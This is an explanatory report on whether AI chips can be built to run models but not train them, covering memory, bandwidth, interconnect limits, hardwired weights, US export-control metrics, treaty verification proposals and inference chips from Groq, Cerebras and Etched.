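# AI chips that can run models but not train them

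## What would it mean for a chip to be unable to train?

An AI chip does the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than an ordinary computer processor can. The most familiar kind, the graphics processing unit, or GPU, can both train new models and run finished ones. Some companies now sell chips that only run finished models, and Taalas, a Toronto startup, has made a chip with the numbers of one particular model permanently built into its circuits. Running models is expensive, and a chip that does less can do it more cheaply. People who work on export controls and international agreements about AI are also interested in these narrower chips. If a chip could run a useful model but could not help anyone build a new one, a state might share it with a rival, or with a country that has no AI industry, while keeping the means of AI development to itself.

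"Unable to train" could mean anything from "slow and expensive at training" to "cannot train, whatever instructions it is given". Telling these apart takes some knowledge of what training involves.

### Weights, inference and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they determine what the model does. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, has eight billion of them. Training sets the weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce output without changing them.

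A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of one, at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies by every weight once and looks back over all the earlier tokens in the conversation. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) counts these operations for Qwen3-1.7B, another small model. The weights account for about 1.7 billion multiplications per token, and looking back over some 16,000 earlier tokens adds 1.9 billion more. The chip keeps a working record of the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess them each time. This cache grows with every token, so even a chip that only runs models needs some memory it can write to, though its weights never have to change.

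Training repeats one short procedure, called a step, many times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on a batch of text, much as in inference, and compares its prediction for each next token with the actual one. It also stores the activations, the intermediate values that each layer produces. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers from the error, using the stored activations to calculate how each weight should change to reduce it. The result is the gradient, which has one value for each weight. Engineers call this method of running forward and then working backward backpropagation. In the update, software called the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly, using the gradient and usually running averages of earlier gradients. Meta trained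 Llama 1, an early model, on about 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which comes to about 350,000 steps.

Each of those steps needs things that inference does not. The chip has to be able to overwrite the weights. It also has to store the gradient, the optimizer's records and the activations. For a model of seven billion weights, the weights, gradient and optimizer's records alone exceed the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so thousands share the work. Typically each group of chips processes different text, and the groups then pool their gradients over links called the interconnect before any of them can take the next step. Copies of a finished model that serve different users have no gradients to pool.

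The word "training" also covers jobs of very different sizes. Pre-training builds a model from scratch on trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with far less data, and one less demanding form of it trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends servers of GPUs with fast links for training models of 70 billion weights or more, and a single GPU for work with LoRA. A chip might therefore be unsuitable for pre-training but adequate for training an adapter, so a claim that a chip cannot train should specify the kind of training.

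### Where a chip keeps its numbers

AI chips differ largely in their memory. SRAM is fast memory on the processor itself, but it takes up a lot of silicon per bit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips beside the processor, holds far more but is slower to access. An H100 GPU reads its 80 GB of HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second and exchanges data with neighbouring GPUs at up to 900 gigabytes per second. Mask ROM holds data that is written during manufacturing and can't be changed afterwards, so correcting a mistake means making a new chip.

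A GPU keeps the weights and the KV cache in HBM because its designers cannot know which model a customer will load, or how large it will be. This generality takes extra energy. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured Nvidia's B300 serving Qwen3-1.7B to one user, it used 994 millijoules per token, while the arithmetic alone needs 0.89. They attribute the excess to the layers of software between the model and the circuits, and to moving weights and KV cache from HBM. They have an interest in the comparison, since they are designing a rival chip that no factory has yet made, and they expect that better-tuned software would roughly halve the GPU's disadvantage. That would still leave a gap of several hundredfold, which largely explains why engineers give up generality on purpose, and losing the ability to train is mostly a side effect.

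### Four degrees of limitation

A limit on training can make it inefficient or physically impossible. If training is only inefficient, the chip can still do it slowly or at great expense, so the limit stops people who are short of time or money and weakens whenever someone finds a better method. If training is physically impossible, the chip lacks the necessary circuits or its memory cannot change, and getting around the limit requires a different chip. The chips discussed in debates about sharing fall into four groups.

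| Chip | What the limit stops | Inefficiency or physics? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU with weakened interconnect | Training one large model across many chips, which spend their time waiting for each other's gradients. | Inefficiency: a single chip, or a small group with fast links, still trains normally. |
| Programmable inference accelerator | Training at a competitive cost, because the memory, links and software suit inference. | Inefficiency: the chip accepts any suitable weights and can do much of the same arithmetic. |
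| Architecture-fixed chip | Running other kinds of network, and the backward pass wherever the designers left out the circuits for it. | Physics for the missing circuits, but only inefficiency for the weights, which another machine can update and load back. |
| Hardwired chip | Any change to the weights built into it. | Physics: the factory's pattern is permanent. |

The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is the best-known GPU with a weakened interconnect. Programmable inference accelerators include Amazon's Inferentia and the chips of the American company Groq. A chip labeled for inference may still be able to train models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point to a blog post about using Inferentia for training and judge that people could repurpose some other inference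 chips without much effort.

Architecture-fixed chips are harder to classify. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's design builds one model structure into the circuits but leaves the weights loadable, so a new task needs new weights but not a new chip. Some other machine has to train those weights. The startup Etched took a similar approach in 2024 with Sohu, a chip for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It announced that Sohu could not run several older kinds of network and would be useless if state-space models, a competing design, displaced the transformer. By mid-2026, according to Converge Digest, Etched was reporting that its systems ran Mamba, which is a state-space model. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* notes that the company has released no third-party benchmark results, so outsiders have little evidence either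 way. But a maker's early statement of what its chip cannot do is a weak basis for a treaty, because the maker has strong commercial reasons to remove the restriction later.

A hardwired chip is designed so that its built-in weights cannot be changed. Taalas's HC1 holds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM, whereas Groq and another American chipmaker, Cerebras, hold weights in SRAM, as Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* explains. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). The physical limit covers only the built-in weights, though. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, advertises support for LoRA adapters, and the KV cache needs writable memory in any case.

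In the table, chips with firmer limits on training are tied more closely to one design or one model, which is a drawback because models age quickly. The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* already called old when the chip came out. A GPU with slow links can run newer models, but it can also train small ones.

### Where the policy interest comes from

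In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly on the basis of their interconnect bandwidth. The H800's bandwidth was low enough to avoid the restrictions. A year later, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government dropped interconnect from the technical parameters and brought a wider range of chips under control. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which writes export controls for the Commerce Department, asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train large models "with capabilities of concern". Chips with such a safeguard could be exempt from the controls.

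The Bureau's example was again a limit on communication, but a much stricter one than the H800's. A seller would supply a fixed set of up to, for example, 256 AI chips with fast links among themselves. Traffic between the set and the outside world could not exceed 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. By comparison, a single H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. At two bytes per weight, the gradient of a 70-billion-weight model would take 140 seconds to leave the set, and ordinary training across several sets would require this at every step. Users could still send questions and receive answers, because text contains far less data. To stop buyers from wiring sets together, each chip would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in tamperproof hardware. The Bureau asked for proposals that would be hard to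 circumvent, along with their costs, timelines and likely demand.

The request openly accepted that buyers could still train small and medium models. It called only for a chip that cannot join a large training run, so a GPU with a sufficiently weakened interconnect would do. The idea is still discussed in policy circles. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes fixed sets and bandwidth limits to prevent unauthorized training. Actual policy has gone in a different direction. In January 2026, the Bureau formalized a decision to permit exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a GPU that can both train and run models, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes.

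A second group came to the idea from arms control. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. They asked how countries that had agreed to limit large training runs could check on one another. An operator can show that its chips are busy with something else, which requires logs, inspectors or access to secret code. If it can instead show that the chips are incapable of a large run, most of that monitoring becomes unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart therefore hoped for chips that run models but are "highly inefficient for AI training". They rated such chips as moderately feasible, estimated that they would take one to four years to develop, and added that not all existing inference chips are limited enough.

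They rated bandwidth limits on groups of existing chips as more feasible, and achievable in under a year. But such limits depend on how people train models now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI researchers, treats chips on slow cables as fit for inference and not for training, but only "using the algorithms of 2025". Better methods for training across slow links would make the limit less effective, which is partly why a limit built into the chip looks attractive. MIRI's 2026 restatement of the case, *Summary*, calls for chips designed solely for inference rather than merely specialized for it. It concedes that Groq's chips and Sohu would probably be poor at pre-training, if they could do it at all, but says a determined state might use them anyway. Any limit that works by making training inefficient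 has this weakness, because the governments a treaty most needs to bind are the ones best able to pay the extra cost.

Verifying an agreement does not require anyone to share technology, but sharing becomes relevant when the agreement needs something to offer the countries that accept its limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Secure Chips Agreement, proposed by the researcher Haydn Belfield, is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounce nuclear weapons. Chips that can run models but not train them seem like a natural counterpart to civilian nuclear reactors.

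Sharing such chips is meant to give recipients useful AI without the means to train. The AI might not be useful if the only chips with a firm enough limit run models that nobody wants by the time the chips arrive. Recipients might also still be able to train. A patient recipient could train on the chips anyway, copy the weights out and continue training them elsewhere, or move its inference onto the shared chips and use its own GPUs for training. Scher and Thiergart also expect much of the danger to come from further training of finished models or from running them, and a chip that blocks only pre-training would prevent neither.

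## Which hardware features separate training from running a model?

If a figure on a chip's data sheet showed that the chip could not train models, an agreement could name that figure, and an inspector or export official could check it without knowing what the owner will run. The candidate features are memory capacity, memory speed, supported number formats, links to other chips, the ability to rewrite weights, and software. Training and inference make different demands on all of them, but falling short on most of them only makes a chip inefficient at training. The one exception is a chip whose weights cannot be changed, which cannot train at all.

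A model of eight billion weights, the size of the one in Taalas's HC1, is small enough to work through by hand.

### Memory capacity

The weights of this model take 16 GB at 16 bits each. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces that to 4 GB at 4 bits. Training takes far more memory. The usual method, mixed-precision training, does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but updates the weights in 32, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. The usual optimizer, Adam, also stores two running averages for every weight.

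| What the chip stores in training | Bytes per weight | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Training Llama 3 8B takes about 128 GB of memory before counting any activations, 32 times the 4 GB of the quantized model. Engineers can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass, but the chip normally keeps at least the numbers that each layer outputs to the next. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so at 16 bits the minimum is about 262 KB for every token in the batch.

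Inference has its own memory demand, the KV cache, which grows with each token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate its size by multiplying the number of layers, the number of key-value heads (the parts of a layer that record earlier tokens), the width of each head and the number of tokens, then doubling because each head stores both a key and a value. For Llama 3 8B at 16 bits, the cache takes 131 KB per token, half the minimum for activations. A conversation of about 4,000 tokens needs 0.5 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens needs 17.2 GB, more than the 16-bit weights themselves.

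Every user has a separate cache. Eight people with conversations of 128,000 tokens would need 138 GB for their caches alone, more than the 128 GB in the table. A cap on memory that stopped someone training this model would therefore also stop them serving it to a few people with long documents. The problem is worse for larger models. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's blocks but all the blocks have to stay in memory. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 experts. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that Cerebras and Groq designed their chips around fast on-chip SRAM but had to add external memory when language models outgrew it.

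A shortage of memory is also easy to work around. Two 80 GB GPUs can share the 128 GB. Training a LoRA adapter takes much less memory. With 20 million trainable weights at 16 bytes each, it would add 0.3 GB to the 4 GB of frozen weights, plus activations for the text being processed.

### Memory bandwidth

Running a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Ma and Patterson, who work on hardware at Google, describe prefill as similar to training, and decode as very different from both. In training and prefill, the chip applies each weight it fetches to many tokens, but in decode it has to fetch every weight to produce a single token, and it uses each weight once. At 4 bits, our model needs 400 GB per second of memory bandwidth to write 100 tokens per second for one user.

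Engineers express this with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

A chip's speed is limited by either its peak arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs per byte read. If a chip can do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3 terabytes of memory per second, arithmetic speed becomes the limit only above 100 operations per byte. In decode for one user, each two-byte weight is used for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so the chip performs at most 3 trillion operations per second, one percent of its peak. Serving many users together increases the operations per byte because they share the weights, but the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately.

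Inference depends more on memory bandwidth than training does, so a cap on bandwidth slows a chip at generating text before it slows it at training. A designer who wanted a chip that was poor at training would keep the bandwidth and reduce its arithmetic speed. Such a chip could generate text nearly as fast as before, but training on it would take many more chips or much more time.

This works only for decode, though. Operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, so a decode-only chip is a plausible product, but a country with only these chips would process long prompts slowly. If the supplier added chips for prefill, those would have much the same balance of arithmetic and memory as a training chip.

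### Number formats

Inference tolerates low-precision numbers. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a quantization method that compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Training normally relies on floating-point formats, which store a number's scale separately from its digits, because gradients vary enormously in size and the small ones matter. A chip with only 8-bit integer circuits would therefore suit many kinds of inference but be awkward for training.

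Chipmakers have been making training and inference chips more alike in the number formats they support. Patel and Singh report that 8-bit floating point is now standard on recent hardware for both. One variant gives four bits to the scale and three to the digits, and the other gives five and two, which covers a wider range and suits gradients. Inference still needs some higher precision. In models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few activations are about a hundred times larger than the rest, and rounding everything to 8-bit integers badly damages the output. One remedy is to keep those few in 16-bit floating point, which requires the circuits that training uses.

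Even if a chip had only 4-bit integer circuits, software could build a 16-bit multiplication out of sixteen 4-bit ones, much as people multiply long numbers digit by digit, provided it could control the circuits at that level. Training would run at least sixteen times slower for the same number of circuits, but a state with enough chips could make up for the slowdown.

### Links between chips

Training and running a model differ most in how much data the chips have to communicate. When several groups of chips train our model together, each group has to send out a 16 GB gradient at every ordinary step. When the model is running, each token it generates takes about two bytes. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,000.

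A training step involves much more work than generating a token, so the fair comparison is between data rates. Scher and Thiergart compare them for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. During each 6.2-second training step, a group must send about 812 GB and receive as much again, or 131 GB per second each way. Scher and Thiergart estimate that if the same group served the model to users, its text would take 85 KB per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second between groups. Our model's gradient would take about 36 hours to cross such a link, which could still carry about 59,000 tokens per second.

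Better training methods shrink the ratio. Scher and Thiergart also consider groups that exchange a hundred times less data, a hundred times less often. This cuts the required rate for the 405-billion-weight model to 13.1 MB per second, still about 150 times what text needs. However, their limit is set for a model of that size. Under the same assumptions, the 8-billion-weight model would send 160 MB every hundred steps. At 1 megabit per second, that takes about 21 minutes, or 13 seconds per step, which is slow but workable. A model this small can also train inside one group, where the limit doesn't apply.

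The limit also makes running models harder. Loading the large model's weights over the restricted link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let operators open a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Images and video need far more data than text, and the link might not be able to carry them at all.

Fast links between the chips in a group mostly no longer distinguish training hardware from inference hardware. Ma and Patterson write that before large language models, inference in data centres usually ran on one chip while training needed a supercomputer, so fast links were a fair sign that a machine was for training. Now a single model often does not fit on one chip. At 16 bits per weight, the 405-billion-weight model does not fit on a server with eight H100s, and the chips that serve it have to exchange intermediate results for every token. These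 messages are small and frequent, so delay matters more than bandwidth, whereas training moves large blocks of data and mostly needs bandwidth.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow restrictions on both bandwidth and latency between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Within a group of chips that serves a large model, added latency would hurt inference before it hurt training. The restriction therefore separates the two only when it applies to links that leave the group. Which links those are depends on how the building is cabled, which chip data sheets don't record.

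### Rewriting the weights

Training overwrites every weight at every step, while inference only reads the weights after the model is loaded. Ma and Patterson propose exploiting this with high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives. They estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB, against 48 GB for a current stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the same read speed. Flash wears out with frequent rewriting, so it suits weights that rarely change.

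An inference chip that stored model weights in flash would restrict only the training of models too large for the system's ordinary memory. Rewriting the flash at every training step would soon wear it out. But the system would still need ordinary memory for the KV cache, which changes with every token, and a trainer could keep the changing weights there.

Mask ROM is the only item on the list that creates a difference in kind between training and inference, and this applies only to the weights stored in it, not to an adapter. The backward pass is a separate obstacle because it uses the same weights with their rows and columns swapped. A chip that moves data through its weights in one direction cannot run it unless the designers also built a reverse path.

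### Compiler and software

A compiler turns a model into instructions that a chip can carry out. For inference, it has to handle the forward pass and the KV cache. For training, the software must also derive the backward pass, run the optimizer and exchange gradients with other chips. A company whose customers only run models may never write this training software, in which case its chip cannot train models in practice.

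The backward pass consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass. Scher and Thiergart give this as the basic reason why training and running a model are hard to tell apart on a chip. They make a partial exception for chips that run operations in an inflexible order, some of which may already be poor enough at training to count as inference-only. Even with these chips, they expect people to put substantial effort into overcoming the limits.

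A maker could instead lock the chip so that it accepts only approved programs. The H100 already does part of this by checking for signed firmware when it starts. According to Ansari, a substantial gap remains between commercial protections of this kind and ones that would resist a state with physical possession of the chip. A locked chip would still be capable of training, so the restriction would last only until someone broke the lock.

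### What export law measures

American export controls already sort AI chips by specification, using two numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the definitions:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area

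MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the length of the larger number being multiplied, and if a chip supports several lengths, the calculation uses the one that gives the highest total. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the logic made with non-planar transistors.

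The strictest tier of export controls covers chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and chips with 1,600 or more whose performance density is at least 5.92. The second test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could otherwise buy in large numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this two-tier scheme in October 2023, replacing an earlier, more complicated test.

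The chip in the roofline example, with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores exactly 4,800. If its logic covers 800 square millimetres, its performance density is 6. A chip that does only 4-bit integer operations, at 1,200 trillion per second, also scores 4,800, although it would be very poor for training. The formulas multiply speed by bit width, whether the numbers are integers or floating point, and leave out memory, links and whether the weights can change. The multiply-accumulate operation doesn't distinguish training from running a model, because the forward and backward passes both consist largely of it. The regulation covers GPUs, in-memory processors and application-specific chips. It treats chips for data centres differently from others, but has no category for chips that only run models.

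The scores are also a poor measure of how well a chip runs a model. Total processing performance measures peak arithmetic speed, most of which goes unused during decode. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

The omission makes sense given the purpose of the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes that purpose as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain both to develop and to deploy frontier models. The November 2026 rule it summarizes keeps the same measure, requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million in total processing performance, added up across chips.

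The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, goes a little further. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth. By the reasoning above, the bandwidth limit affects running models at least as much as training them. Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in its package, but the rule limits neither. To address training, the rule requires that where a buyer rents the chips out, the exporter confirm that weights trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission. This requirement implies that chips eligible for case-by-case review can still train models.

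### Watching the chip instead

Technical reviews of hardware governance put little weight on specifications either. None of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's April 2026 review is a chip that can only run models. The closest is a limit on links between chips. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative and limits on a data centre's wiring as achievable in the near term. The review finds no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart offer their figure of 1 megabit per second only as a worked illustration.

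Ansari does rate classifying a workload while it runs as usable today. Programs have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model by examining power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Those results come from cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against an operator trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart think many such signals would be easy to fake, for instance if an operator accepted 20% slower training to make it look like inference.

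Proposals for international agreements show the same preference. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, five limit bandwidth or latency, and only two limit a chip's calculation speed and numerical precision. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to hold inside known facilities, but they have in mind one enforced by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, with the option of switching the chips off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features that log what a chip does, taps on the network, power sensors and similar devices, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states to find ways around the technical layers until there is substantial further research.

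All of this requires access to the chips, the building or its staff. A state that ships chips abroad as a benefit may have no such access, and would then still have to rely on the specification.

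## Which chips are sold for inference, and how do they compare with GPUs?

Most chips sold for inference are designed to fetch weights faster during decode. Groq and Cerebras keep the weights in SRAM on the processor, and Etched combines SRAM with HBM. Customers can load new weights onto all three companies' chips at any time. Groq's and Cerebras's chips are much faster than GPUs for a single user. It is harder to establish whether running a model on them also takes fewer chips, less electricity or less money per token, because most of the published figures come from the makers.

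### How an SRAM chip runs a model

Groq's language processing unit, or LPU, is a dataflow chip, which passes data along a planned path between many small compute and memory units. The current version, the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia, which now sells the chip. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 576 times as much memory, 288 GB of HBM, but 3DTested gives its read speed as only 22 terabytes per second.

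Read speed limits how fast one user can get text. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, takes up 31 GB at 8 bits per weight, and the hardware has to read all of it for every token. One Rubin GPU needs 1.4 milliseconds for that, so it can write at most about 710 tokens per second for one user, unless it uses a shortcut such as guessing several tokens ahead. At the LPU's read speed, the same read takes 0.2 milliseconds, which allows about 4,800 tokens per second.

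A GPU schedules data transfers while it runs and caches recently used data in case the program needs it again. An LPU doesn't use caches, and its compiler sets the whole schedule before the program starts, down to the clock cycle: where each block of weights sits, when the multiplying circuits use it, and when the result leaves for another chip. Data travels in blocks of 320 bytes. Memory units feed the blocks to matrix units, which multiply and add. Vector units then do simpler operations on each number, and switch units rearrange the results for the next layer.

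The fixed timetable matters most between chips. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, writes the time for one transfer as

transfer time = A + N/B

where A is the fixed delay before the first bit moves, N is the amount of data and B is the speed of the link. When N is large, A hardly matters. But chips that serve one user at high speed exchange many tiny pieces of data. A 320-byte block takes about 23 nanoseconds to cross one of the LPU's links, so a setup delay of even one microsecond would last more than forty times as long as the transfer itself. Because both ends of an LPU link follow the same timetable, there is almost nothing to set up. The sender transmits on the cycle when the data is ready, and the receiver uses it on the cycle when it arrives. The chips' clocks drift slightly, and a hardware protocol corrects the drift so that hundreds of LPUs stay in step.

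The compiler can also handle programs other than language models. In December 2026, Nvidia (2026) described how LPUs can find errors in quantum computers while those computers are running, which takes quite different programs. This flexibility is one reason not to assume that such a chip can't train models.

### How many chips a model needs

Fast memory in such small amounts means that a model has to spread over many chips. The minimum is a simple division:

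number of LPUs = number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ 500 MB

Nvidia's LPX rack holds 256 of these chips, for a total of 128 GB of SRAM. At one byte per weight, the division gives these results, all rounded up.

| Model | Size of weights | LPUs | LPX racks | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 GB | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 GB | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 GB | 810 | 4 | 2 |
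| A model with 2 trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 4,000 | 16 | 7 |

Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 8 doubles the number of LPUs needed, and storing it in 4 bits halves the number. Someone who diverted LPUs from a legitimate buyer would need hundreds of them to run a large model, while two diverted GPUs could hold the same weights.

These counts leave out the KV cache, which must also be in fast memory for the chip to keep its speed. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up 13.1 GB, or 27 LPUs, more than the weights do. After loading the weights, a full rack has 120 GB of SRAM left, enough for nine such conversations, while one Rubin GPU has room for 21. Nvidia also puts 12 TB of DDR5, ordinary server memory, in each rack, but it is far slower to read than SRAM.

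### From Groq to Nvidia

Groq's chip design now reaches the market mainly through Nvidia, the company Groq set out to compete with. In December 2025 Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and it hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and president, Sunny Madra. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU and the LPX rack in March 2026. Full production began in August, and the cloud provider Nebius was the first customer to commit (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). In mid-2026 Groq was still selling access to models through its own cloud service.

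The best-known figure for the new system comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that run them. It measured a median of 3,431 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token prompt. The median was 3,382 with a 10,000-token prompt, so the longer prompt did not slow the system down. Nvidia published both results and the test conditions. The system was in Nvidia's own data centre and ran in a configuration Nvidia had chosen. Artificial Analysis counted tokens with one standard tokenizer for all models, and both companies checked that the setup did not lower output quality.

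The measurement was independent, but Nvidia set up the hardware for it. It covers one model, far smaller than the trillion-weight models Nvidia says the system is for, and it measures speed for one user. Nvidia's post leaves out how many users the system was serving at the time and how much power it drew. Nvidia itself ran a separate coding benchmark, on which the same system reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second.

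### Cerebras

Cerebras avoids much of the traffic between chips by making each chip very large. A factory normally cuts a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across, into many chips, but Cerebras turns almost the whole disc into one processor. According to the specifications in ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), the latest version, the WSE-3 Turbo, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM, which it reads at 43.2 petabytes per second, 288 times as fast as an LPU. At 8 bits per weight, Gemma 4 31B fits on one wafer and Llama 3.1 405B needs ten.

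In August 2026 Cerebras unveiled the CS-4, a rack with three of these wafers. The wafer has the same transistor count, memory and manufacturing process as its predecessor. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, the technology site The Register concluded that Cerebras had doubled the clock speed of an existing design.

Cerebras pitched the CS-4 as an inference machine, but it also sells its wafers for training. When the company filed to go public in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) described its two hosted services, a Training Cloud and an Inference Cloud. Cerebras claimed in the filing that many customers had trained models more than ten times faster than on leading GPU systems of the same generation. A list of inference-only chips based on marketing would therefore wrongly include Cerebras's processor.

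Demand for Cerebras's chips has grown quickly. OpenAI signed a contract worth more than $10 billion in January 2026, and Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have since become customers. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, put the order backlog at $26 billion at the end of the third quarter, a significant part of it from OpenAI. Adjusted revenue for the quarter was about $231 million, so Cerebras has yet to deliver most of what it has sold.

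### Etched

Etched has shipped hardware that runs more kinds of model than the transformer-only chip it announced in 2024. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) reported in August that the first rack had gone to Jane Street, a trading firm. Kleiner Perkins, an Etched investor, wrote the following month that Jane Street was already running production work on it, and that the founders had widened their bet from transformers to inference in general. Etched's systems ran Mamba as well as transformers by June, although Converge Digest still listed the product as a "Transformer ASIC" that month.

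The memory has also become more like a GPU's. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes a system whose chips share a mix of HBM and SRAM over fast links. The company argues that chips with only SRAM give up too much memory capacity and arithmetic speed, and that HBM alone is too slow for a single user. Etched also runs its arithmetic circuits at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. The energy a transistor uses to switch is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter, though the circuits also switch more slowly. Etched says its chips can sustain more than 80% of their peak arithmetic speed on large models, while other chips often manage less than half because they overheat.

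These are the maker's claims. Jane Street said it was pleased with its early results, but it led the $700 million funding round that Etched announced on the same day, so it has a stake in the product's reputation.

### The cloud companies' own chips

The largest cloud companies also design chips, mostly for their own data centres, and rent them out instead of selling them. Amazon has two lines, Inferentia for running models and Trainium for training them, though customers also run models on Trainium. Google introduced Ironwood in 2025 as its first processor designed specifically for inference, then offered it to customers for training as well. In January 2026, Microsoft announced Maia 200, an inference accelerator that uses HBM.

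The cloud companies keep their chips, so a foreign government would normally use one through a remote account, which the company can close.

### Speed, throughput, power and cost

"Faster than a GPU" can mean that a chip sends text to each user more quickly, or that it produces more tokens per second across all its users. Serving more users at once on a GPU raises the total, because they share the weights it fetches, but each user receives text more slowly. Two other measures are tokens per watt and cost per token, and a system can lead on one of the four while trailing on the rest.

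The evidence is strongest on speed for one user. Artificial Analysis' *Groq* reports that in mid-2026, customers of Groq's public cloud got 891 tokens per second for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 645 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even with these smaller models, the service was well short of the speed Nvidia showed with Gemma 4 31B, probably because it ran on older chips. Nvidia says the most popular AI coding tools run at around 60 tokens per second, although they use much larger models.

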